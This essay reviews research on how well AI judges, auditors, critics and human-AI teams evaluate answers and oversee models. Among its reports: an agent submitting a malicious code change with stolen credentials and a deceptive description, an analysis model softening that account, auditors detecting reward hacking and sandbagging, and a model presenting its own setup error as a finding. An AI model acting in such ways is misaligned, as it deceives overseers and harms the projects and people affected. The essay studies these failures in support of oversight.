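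In November 2026, AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, where answers are less settled. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran the test, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. This fits the contrast between JudgeBench, where the best judges make few errors, and fields where nobody can work out or look up the correct verdict. But these studies used different judges, experts and measures, so they do not show how fields rank in difficulty.

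### The order and length of answers

The order in which a judge sees two answers should not affect its verdict. Norman and colleagues tested whether it does by showing AI judges each pair in both orders. Across the two orders, an unbiased judge should favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points off, and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points off, so it favoured one position about 69% of the time.

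The order of the answers seems to matter most when the judge can't identify the better one. When the order was swapped, GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench comparisons but on 38.0% of the harder JudgeBench comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could solve most JudgeBench items, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Repeating the same test doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge in the study, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because it made the same choice each time it saw the same pair in the same order. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but its choices wouldn't depend on the quality of the answers. The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and accept its verdict only if it picks the same answer both times, which doubles the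 number of judgments.

Answer length used to bias AI judges more than it does now. A longer answer has more room for points that earn credit, and it can look thorough even if the extra text adds nothing. Norman and colleagues cite studies from around 2023 in which length and style explained 20–40% of the variation in verdicts. In their own tests, the difference in length between two answers had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). They used only one set of instructions for comparing answers and warn that the bias could return under different instructions or on other tasks.

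### A judge's own answers

A model that often prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Yang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing answers of nearly equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal in quality if their scores were within 0.25 points.

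Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted the rate at which it picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. This removes the effect of general preferences, such as favoring bullet points.

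LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of these comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%. This 30.7-point self-preference was the largest in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, picking its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. In total, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models', and three had no clear bias.

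A score near zero does not always mean a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B was one of the three models without a clear bias, but it picked the designated answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, whether or not that answer was its own. A judge with stable preferences would do so about half the time. This model was probably responding to the order of the answers rather than their content.

The results also depend on the two scoring models. If they underrated a model's answers, that model would look biased even when it was right to prefer its own answers. Yang and colleagues checked the scores against three human experts on deliberately difficult cases, and the scores and experts agreed on whether answers were equally good 79.8% of the time.

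Self-preference may come from familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found a significant bias in GPT-4 even though the model wasn't told which text was its own. The study suggests that judges favour text they would have been likely to write. If so, a judge could also mark down an expert's answer for being unlike what the judge would write. But familiarity cannot be the only factor, because it doesn't explain the nine models that preferred other models' answers.

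Studies disagree on whether stronger models show less self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less of it in larger models, possibly because they are better at assessing quality. Yang and colleagues found that more capable models often showed as much or more. To reduce the bias, they had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

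### Many rules at once

Judges often have to check an answer against a long list of rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues showed in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026) that a judge that finds a violation when it checks one rule can miss it when it checks the whole list. They used 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave.

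In one case, a parent asked whether a 10-year-old could safely take melatonin for sleep. The AI replied that melatonin was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without advising the parent to talk to a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57 rules at once.

Inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict is correct, but some examples leave little doubt. In one, someone asked an AI whether their family would be better off if they died, and the AI said yes. Olmo 3 32B, an open model, found that the reply broke the rule against encouraging self-harm when it checked only that rule, but found no violation when it checked all 57.

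Liao and colleagues found that the judges were almost always more lenient with the full list and that every model they tested became less consistent as the list grew. The cause is uncertain. In its written reasoning on the melatonin case, Haiku assessed the reply "on balance" and noted a possible minor concern about a missing disclaimer. This suggests the judge formed an overall impression instead of checking each rule. A reply that follows 56 rules and breaks one can easily make a good impression.

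Training the judge further and writing clearer rules reliably helped, but telling it to reason in a structured way did not. Another option is to check each criterion separately, as the judge in DEEPRUBRIC does, but this takes 57 judgments instead of one. It can also miss problems that appear only when rules interact, such as when one rule makes an exception to another.

### Errors that judges share

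A vote among judges can correct only the mistakes they don't share. If three judges each get 20% of verdicts wrong, independently, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and their perfect agreement can make the panel look more trustworthy than it is.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found signs of such shared errors in a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three AI judges and three human annotators scored models' legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the AI judges and only 0.09 among the humans. Yet each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, between 0.16 and 0.33. The AI judges seem to have shared a scoring pattern that the human annotators did not follow.

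The human figure of 0.09 is low partly because the annotators gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, and chance-corrected measures can understate agreement when scores vary so little. The annotators' average is also an imprecise standard, which limits how closely any judge could match it. The study is therefore better evidence that AI judges resemble one another than that they were wrong about the cases.

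Using judges from different companies may not solve the problem. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that a panel of judges from several companies gave more reliable verdicts, but those verdicts were no closer to the clinicians' when tied votes counted as approval. Results looked better when a response needed every judge's approval, or when the panel left out the judge from the company whose model wrote the response. The researchers treat both as ideas to test on a larger sample. Requiring unanimous approval helps when judges are too lenient, but not when they all overlook the same problem.

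### Reading more than people can check

AI judges sometimes have to assess records too long for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents at work, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Three investigators had six days on site, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

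These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while making an early version of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. It was difficult to check because short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without context.

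GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a software project, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the original account might have overstated the problem, since other AI agents had approved the change. METR worries that such summaries made the agents' conduct look better than it was. The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of this.

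METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But people could not have read the material in the time available, so the investigators had to choose between imperfect AI analysis and a much narrower investigation.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how often AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, detect misbehaviour in transcripts from an earlier METR dataset that people had already labelled. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

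A 5% false-alarm rate becomes a problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with these error rates would flag about 80 of those 100 and miss the other 20. It would also flag 495 harmless transcripts, so about six in seven flagged transcripts would be false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is but are not suitable when it is important to catch nearly every case.

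## What counts as matching a brilliant expert when experts disagree?

A claim that an AI judge matches human experts can mean that it matches the typical rater, the consensus of an expert panel, the best individual expert, or the truth as it later emerges. When experts disagree, which judge scores best depends on which of these standards is used. If judges are scored on agreement with the experts, one that is right more often than the experts can score lower than one that copies them.

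### Four standards, four winners

Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of the questions and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

A judge that copies the expert majority scores 100% for agreement. If the majority is right 89.6% of the time, a judge that is right 95% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the experts is better, but it agrees with the majority only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.896 + 0.05 × 0.104). When the two disagree, this judge is right in about 69% of cases, but a test of agreement counts every disagreement as the judge's error.

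The table adds to the example a typical rater who is right 60% of the time and a brilliant expert outside the panel who is right 92% of the time. They also make their mistakes independently. Each figure in the table is the share of questions on which the judge's answer matches the standard.

| Judge | Typical rater | Panel majority | Best expert | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the typical rater | 100% | 57.9% | 58.4% | 60% |
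| Copies the panel majority | 57.9% | 100% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Copies the best expert | 58.4% | 83.3% | 100% | 92% |
| Is right 95% of the time | 59% | 85.6% | 87.8% | 95% |

A different judge scores highest in each column. The most accurate judge scores 59% when measured against the typical rater, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

If all three panel members make the same mistakes, the most accurate judge agrees with their majority only 77% of the time.

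Using the best expert as the standard requires identifying that expert. Where the answers eventually become known, researchers can compare experts' track records. Otherwise they have to rely on reputation, which depends partly on what other experts already believe.

### How disagreement limits a judge's score

Sometimes the panel's average is what people want to know. *TasteBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the way consumers rank food products. On pairs of products, the median taster's ranking matched that of the rest of the panel 65.0% of the time. The best model did slightly better on the same pairs, at 66.1%, but it was far below the paper's approximate ceiling of 82.5%. That ceiling is the reliability of the panel's ranking, estimated by comparing two halves of the panel.

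*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratings of one expert, Emery Cooper of Redwood Research, as its main standard for philosophical arguments. Cooper rated nearly all of the paper's 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and AI risk. The test measures how closely a model's ratings match the human ratings.

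Other researchers also rated some of the arguments. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the differences between raters that even a model giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85 out of 100. Rating arguments makes up 60% of the index. The rest tests logical consistency and decision theory, where a perfect score is possible, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. The gap suggests that the best models still had room to improve, though a model also loses points whenever it marks an argument down for a flaw that Cooper missed.

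Some expert judgments are so inconsistent that researchers have to select among them before they can build a test. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, has models compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checks their choices against those of experienced researchers. At first, raters agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time, close to chance. Having raters discuss their judgments and dropping scores they were unsure of raised agreement to 68%. For the 92 pairs in the benchmark, Anthropic estimates that researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

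Choosing cases that people agree on makes a test more reliable, but it tends to leave out contested proposals, where a brilliant judge might have the most to add.

### Judgments that later events can test

Expert disagreement matters less when the answer eventually becomes known, such as when researchers run an experiment, a forecast comes due, or another laboratory tries to replicate a finding. Researchers can then score the AI judge and the experts against the same outcome, so the judge can outperform every expert.

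Suppose experts give each of 100 events a 50% chance, a judge gives each a 70% chance, and 70 of them happen. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The experts score 0.25 and the judge scores 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), which is better because lower scores mean more accurate forecasts. If researchers had measured only agreement with the experts, the judge would have counted as 20 percentage points off on every event.

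Checking a judge's predictions against outcomes takes many outcomes, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen 30% of the time. Outcomes may also take years, and they exist only for options that someone tried. If a funder rejects a project on a judge's advice, nobody learns whether it would have worked.

No later event will show whether an ethical view is correct or a philosophical argument is sound. Researchers could ask readers to compare an AI's moral advice with a well-known philosopher's, but they would mainly learn which advice readers found more convincing. That would settle who was right only if human approval makes a moral judgment correct. Researchers can partly test the value of an idea by measuring its influence through citations and adoption, but they can also overlook a good idea or take up a bad one.

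### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with human experts at choosing AI experiments, using measured results as the standard. The model receives a research problem, such as choosing better training data, and proposes an experiment. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The first model then proposes another experiment. Keeping the coding model fixed separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and the final score comes from test data that the model never sees.

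The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score, the model would typically need about 17. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

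This is strong evidence that a model can outperform capable specialists at a task involving judgment. But with 24 experts across eight tasks, each task had three on average, so the baseline is the best of a few specialists, not the best in the world. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, so its result comes from the other seven.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and dismissed any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

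Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, and most of the successful ones combined existing methods. The human submissions contained no new components either, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models or humans would be better at inventing one.

A related test had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs. The measure of error compares each miss with how much scores had been changing in that run. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Language models with extra training on the scientific literature have also beaten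 human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments.

### Why the same kind of model can fail at ordinary research work

The research organisation Epoch AI reached a less favourable conclusion when it tested six models on its own work. Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

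An earlier round, published in October, used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

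In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as an important finding about the models rather than a mistake in its own setup. A reader who checked only the calculations might not have noticed the mistake.

TasteVal and Epoch measure different skills, so their results are compatible. *TastyBench*, another project on research judgment, separates strategic taste, which includes choosing a good problem, from tactical taste, which includes designing experiments and interpreting results. TasteVal tests tactical taste on a problem someone else has chosen. The model gets a score after each attempt and can keep improving its solution. Epoch's tasks include planning research projects and deciding what readers need to know, and no program supplies a score along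 the way.

TasteVal includes some evidence that this score matters. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress, and Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times. The experts had worked with the scores available, so the 0.54 figure understates how well the model would compare with them under equal conditions. Four tasks are also too few to rule out chance.

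The two tests also define success differently. In TasteVal, a model does well if it reaches the expert's score using less compute. At Epoch, one serious error can make a piece of work unusable even if the rest is excellent.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested a more ambitious skill by asking AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. In that technique, developed by humans, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The study compared the agents with a single published success, which is a much higher bar than an average researcher's output.

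A company could get the wrong answer if it asked a model whether the model's work matched that of the company's staff. Some AI judges favour their own answers, so the model might rate its own output above better human work.

### Judging ideas and research questions

In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compares AI models directly with a named expert, the political economist Jim Snyder. Hall and Myers had 19 models propose studies of American politics, then paired the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Snyder. For each pair, PhD candidates and AI judges chose which proposal had the more convincing design and which would teach them more about an important question, without knowing who had written either.

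GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, graders preferred the designs of almost all the new leading models to his. The models still mostly lost on the importance of the question, but human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were important. Hall and Myers are unsure whether the models lack good judgment about questions or whether "quality" is too poorly defined here for anyone to measure.

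The win on design also calls for some caution. Many of Snyder's papers were decades old, and the models had summaries of 22 of them to learn from. The graders compared proposals rather than completed studies, so a design that sounded convincing might have failed in practice.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) used a much larger group of experts. 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and whether they would adopt them. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and telling the judges to act as scientists helped only slightly. A small model trained on the ratings did better than the leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

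However, the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth over novelty. A model trained to predict their ratings may learn the same preferences. It could then be a good substitute for a typical reviewer but still be poor at recognising unfamiliar ideas that will later prove important. Testing whether it can recognise them would require following the ideas for years, including some that the reviewers disliked.

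Even when an AI peer reviewer and the author want the same thing, the author must also decide how much to trust a review that finds nothing wrong, because it contains no specific claim to check. If the reviewer points out a gap in an argument, the author can usually check whether the gap exists.

Designing a good test is also a matter of judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November 2026 study, models proposed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The staff are well placed to judge what METR needs, but their verdict is still a panel's opinion, and running a proposed test could show that they had overlooked a good one.

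### Evaluating an answer and the process behind it

When people cannot check an answer directly, they can still consider where it came from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook could evaluate the output by checking the equations, or evaluate the process by asking how its authors learned the subject and wrote the book.

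Most real evaluations combine checking the work with evidence about the motives of whoever produced it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper often has good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good research and not just to please the reader. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so people have to rely more on checking its output. A level of scrutiny that works for human research could therefore be too low for AI research that looks equally good.

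Researchers can gather evidence about an AI's process by studying how it behaves where they can check its answers and whether that behaviour carries over to cases where they cannot. For example, TasteVal's results give some reason to trust Opus 5.5's choice of experiments on a new, similar problem, but much less reason to trust its choice of which problem to work on. Researchers can also try to examine the AI's internal workings.

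Another possibility is to train an AI to imitate a trusted expert. If it imitates the expert reliably enough, people might trust its answers on questions they cannot check. Carlsmith is very uncertain whether this would work, and there may not be enough examples of the expert's work to train on.

His main concern is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. The first has a clear numerical target, such as how well a model predicts text. The second is ordinary science, where people have to judge which experiments are useful and what the results mean, but further experiments and mathematics can correct them. The third is conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the future, where people can only think and argue, with no later result to settle the question.

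Carlsmith considers conceptual research the hardest to evaluate because people have a poor track record at it. Disagreements in philosophy, politics and ethics are more widespread and persistent than in the empirical sciences. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so someone who wants an AI to match a top alignment researcher has to decide whose opinion determines who counts as top.

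He already finds leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual research can progress without waiting for slow experiments, so he does not conclude that AI will be bad at this work. He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, because people can evaluate it more reliably, and then using that automated research to develop and test ways of evaluating conceptual research. He acknowledges that those tests will be harder to run in fields like philosophy, where correct answers are harder to obtain and experts agree less about what good work looks like.

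## Can AI assistance or splitting up a task bring a weaker judge to expert accuracy?

AI assistance often makes non-experts more accurate, but they usually remain less accurate than experts, and sometimes less accurate than the AI working alone. Splitting a task into smaller checks can make each check easy enough for a weaker judge, but mistakes in the checks add up.

### People with a chat assistant

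Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022. They gave people a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters and asked them multiple-choice questions with four options, drawn from MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The QuALITY questions are about short stories, and participants had to answer them without time to read the whole story.

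Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

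Individual participants closed 55% of the performance gap between unassisted people and the expert estimates on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories.

Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On exam questions, some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation each time to check whether the answers were consistent. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

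The results exclude one participant from each group. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the assistant, so they didn't count as non-experts. Removing them makes sense in a sandwiching experiment, but it also hides people the assistant might not have helped.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which is impossible when nobody knows it. They probably learned little from this, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points from the first half of the questions to the second. A bigger concern is that when the group's combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was still wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

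### Deferring to the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Bowman's data in *Confirmation Bias* and suggested that some of the gains may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 55%. A model is right 65% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. If the person copies the model's answers to the other 60%, they score 79% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65). This is well above what either scores alone, even though the person never evaluated any of the model's answers.

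This strategy stops helping as models improve. If a later model knows everything the person knows and is right on 95% of the remaining questions, it scores 97% by itself. A person who copies its answers also scores 97% and catches none of its mistakes.

On the exam questions, participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. They were most accurate when they sent none. This is only suggestive, because people may have had shorter conversations about easier questions. On the story questions, the number of messages made no significant difference. Participants couldn't have known those answers in advance, so deference is unlikely to explain the gain on the story questions. Looking up quotations may have given them a way to check the assistant.

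Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they knew little about. The 192 participants each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to copy them.

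Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but there was no significant overall benefit. The arguments did seem to help when the model's own answer was wrong.

In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had originally been wrong. In 40 of these, they drew out contradictions in what it told them or combined several pieces of information. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions may not work on models that are consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

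### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in that experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers each answer 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

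Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than someone who always agreed with it. Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without any AI. They averaged 73%, and two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. A group of ten is too small to establish that seeing an AI's answer does harm, but those two scores show that careful research could settle many of the questions.

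The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as a sign that the answer was correct, which is a form of confirmation bias. The list may have helped little because many of its suggestions were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

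Recchia and colleagues stress that these results apply to two simple forms of help on two-option questions and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The results do suggest that any method should at least beat simply accepting the model's answer.

### Asking people only when the AI is unsure

Another approach is to let the AI judge without people in the cases where it is usually right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers judged for accuracy.

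The fact-checking model breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations and gives a verdict. It repeats this 50 times per sentence. Its answer is the most common verdict, and its confidence is the share of usable runs that reached it. If all 50 runs are usable and 45 return "accurate", its confidence is 90%.

The AI's verdict stands when its confidence is above 62%, and otherwise a majority vote of human raters decides. This rule sent 280 sentences, about 15%, to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%, while people voting on every sentence reached only 80.6%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain could be slightly smaller on new ones.

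They then tested whether the AI could help people judge the 280 sentences on which it had low confidence. Only one of nine forms of help significantly improved accuracy. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the quotations helped them most when the AI was right, bringing them to 86% accuracy, but made them less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The quotations alone helped when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3% for unassisted raters) and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People could apparently use the evidence without adopting the AI's conclusion.

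In a larger follow-up, raters who saw the quotations brought the combined system to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because many of them may have done the task in an earlier round. Later, more experienced raters brought the system to 90.3% without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. By then, showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

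The method works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues could check this because careful human raters had already labelled every sentence. On questions no expert can answer, an AI could be confidently wrong, and the rule would never send those cases to a person.

Jain and colleagues expect oversight to still need people even if AI becomes better at rating facts. They argue that people are the source of information about human values, which keep changing. An AI might predict people's preferences well in familiar situations, but the researchers doubt it could work out what people want in completely new ones without asking them.

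This gives people a special role in deciding which outcomes are desirable, but not in deciding factual questions such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Even on their own values, people can give poor answers when they are rushed or don't understand the consequences. An AI could learn to predict what a panel of people would decide, but someone would need to check those predictions against real people's decisions.

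### Critics that look for flaws

A critic is a model that lists flaws in an answer so that a judge can check them. It is useful when confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. A programmer might read past a bug but recognise it immediately when a critic points it out.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested AI critics on summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writer had deliberately made hard to detect. People who saw eight AI-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people who saw none. The summaries' writers considered about the same share of each group's complaints valid, so the critiques had not simply led people to accept bad complaints.

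The models also seemed to detect flaws that they did not describe. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad ones with how well it could explain what was wrong, and found no clear sign that the gap shrinks in larger models. This gap limits oversight by critique, because the judge can act only on the flaws that the critic reports.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic at OpenAI to find mistakes in code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record their locations. The same programmers then compared several critiques of the code they had altered, and the researchers used RLHF to train the critic to write the kind the programmers preferred.

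The critic caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each task. Many of the reviewers didn't know the particular software tools involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could still outperform the critic, so this isn't a comparison with the best programmers.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it were about as thorough as the critic alone but reported fewer false bugs, so the reviewers mainly helped by rejecting bad criticism. The researchers did not test whether training a model on these better reviews would improve the code it writes, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

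More recent work has tried to make critics better judges. *Critique-RL* (2025) first rewards a critic for telling right answers from wrong ones, then also trains it to give feedback that helps another model improve its answer. The first stage uses rule-based rewards, which suit tasks where a program can check the answer, but the trained critics also improved on tasks they had not seen.

A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model scored 40% on problems from the American mathematics competition AIME, and a stronger one scored 71.67%. After the stronger model revised its answers using the weaker one's critiques, it scored 75%, equivalent to solving two more problems out of 60. The benefit was smaller when the critiques were poor.

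The stronger model decided how to use each critique, so the result doesn't show the weaker model could have judged the answers itself. Some of the gain could also come from a second try. Saunders and colleagues found that when models made a similar number of attempts, revising without a critique seemed to work at least as well as revising with one.

### Splitting a judgment into smaller ones

A judge with a critic's help must still decide whether each reported flaw is real, and on a hard task that decision may be too difficult. Recursive oversight deals with this by splitting the decision into easier ones, or by using one supervised model to help supervise the next.

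Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a version called iterated amplification in 2018. It repeats three steps:

1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines its answers.
2. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
3. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions in the same way.

If a person with the model's help gives better answers than the model alone, each round provides the model with a better teacher.

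Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in the same year. It trains models on people's evaluations instead of on combined answers. People first train helpers on tasks they can evaluate unaided, such as finding errors in code. The helpers then assist people in evaluating a harder task, and those evaluations train a reward model for a more capable system, which can become a helper in the next round. McAleese and colleagues say critique is only the first step of this process and that they do not know whether critique would work for later steps.

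Saunders and colleagues note that both proposals assume checking the help is easier than checking the original task. If checking the help takes as much expertise as the original judgment, the judge is no better off.

Suppose a model writes a 60-page report concluding that a new drug prevents strokes, and the judge has only basic medical training. The judge can't evaluate the whole report, so a helper splits the conclusion into three claims: that the trial assigned patients to the drug at random, that the analysis counted strokes correctly, and that earlier trials found similar effects. To check the last claim, the judge can read the relevant passages in the earlier trials.

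The judge may still find it too hard to tell whether the analysis counted strokes correctly. A helper splits that claim again by asking whether the program included every patient, whether it counted anyone twice, and whether its output matches the table in the report. The judge checks these points, uses the results to decide whether the count is correct, and then returns to the main conclusion.

Splitting up the task can go wrong. The helper may leave out a question, such as whether patients who quit the trial had more strokes than those who stayed. The claims can also all be true without supporting the conclusion. For example, the trial might have been sound but included only people under 60, while the report recommends the drug for people over 80.

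Some judgments may be hard to split. A judge can separately assess a research project's cost, originality and chance of success, but must still decide how much each matters.

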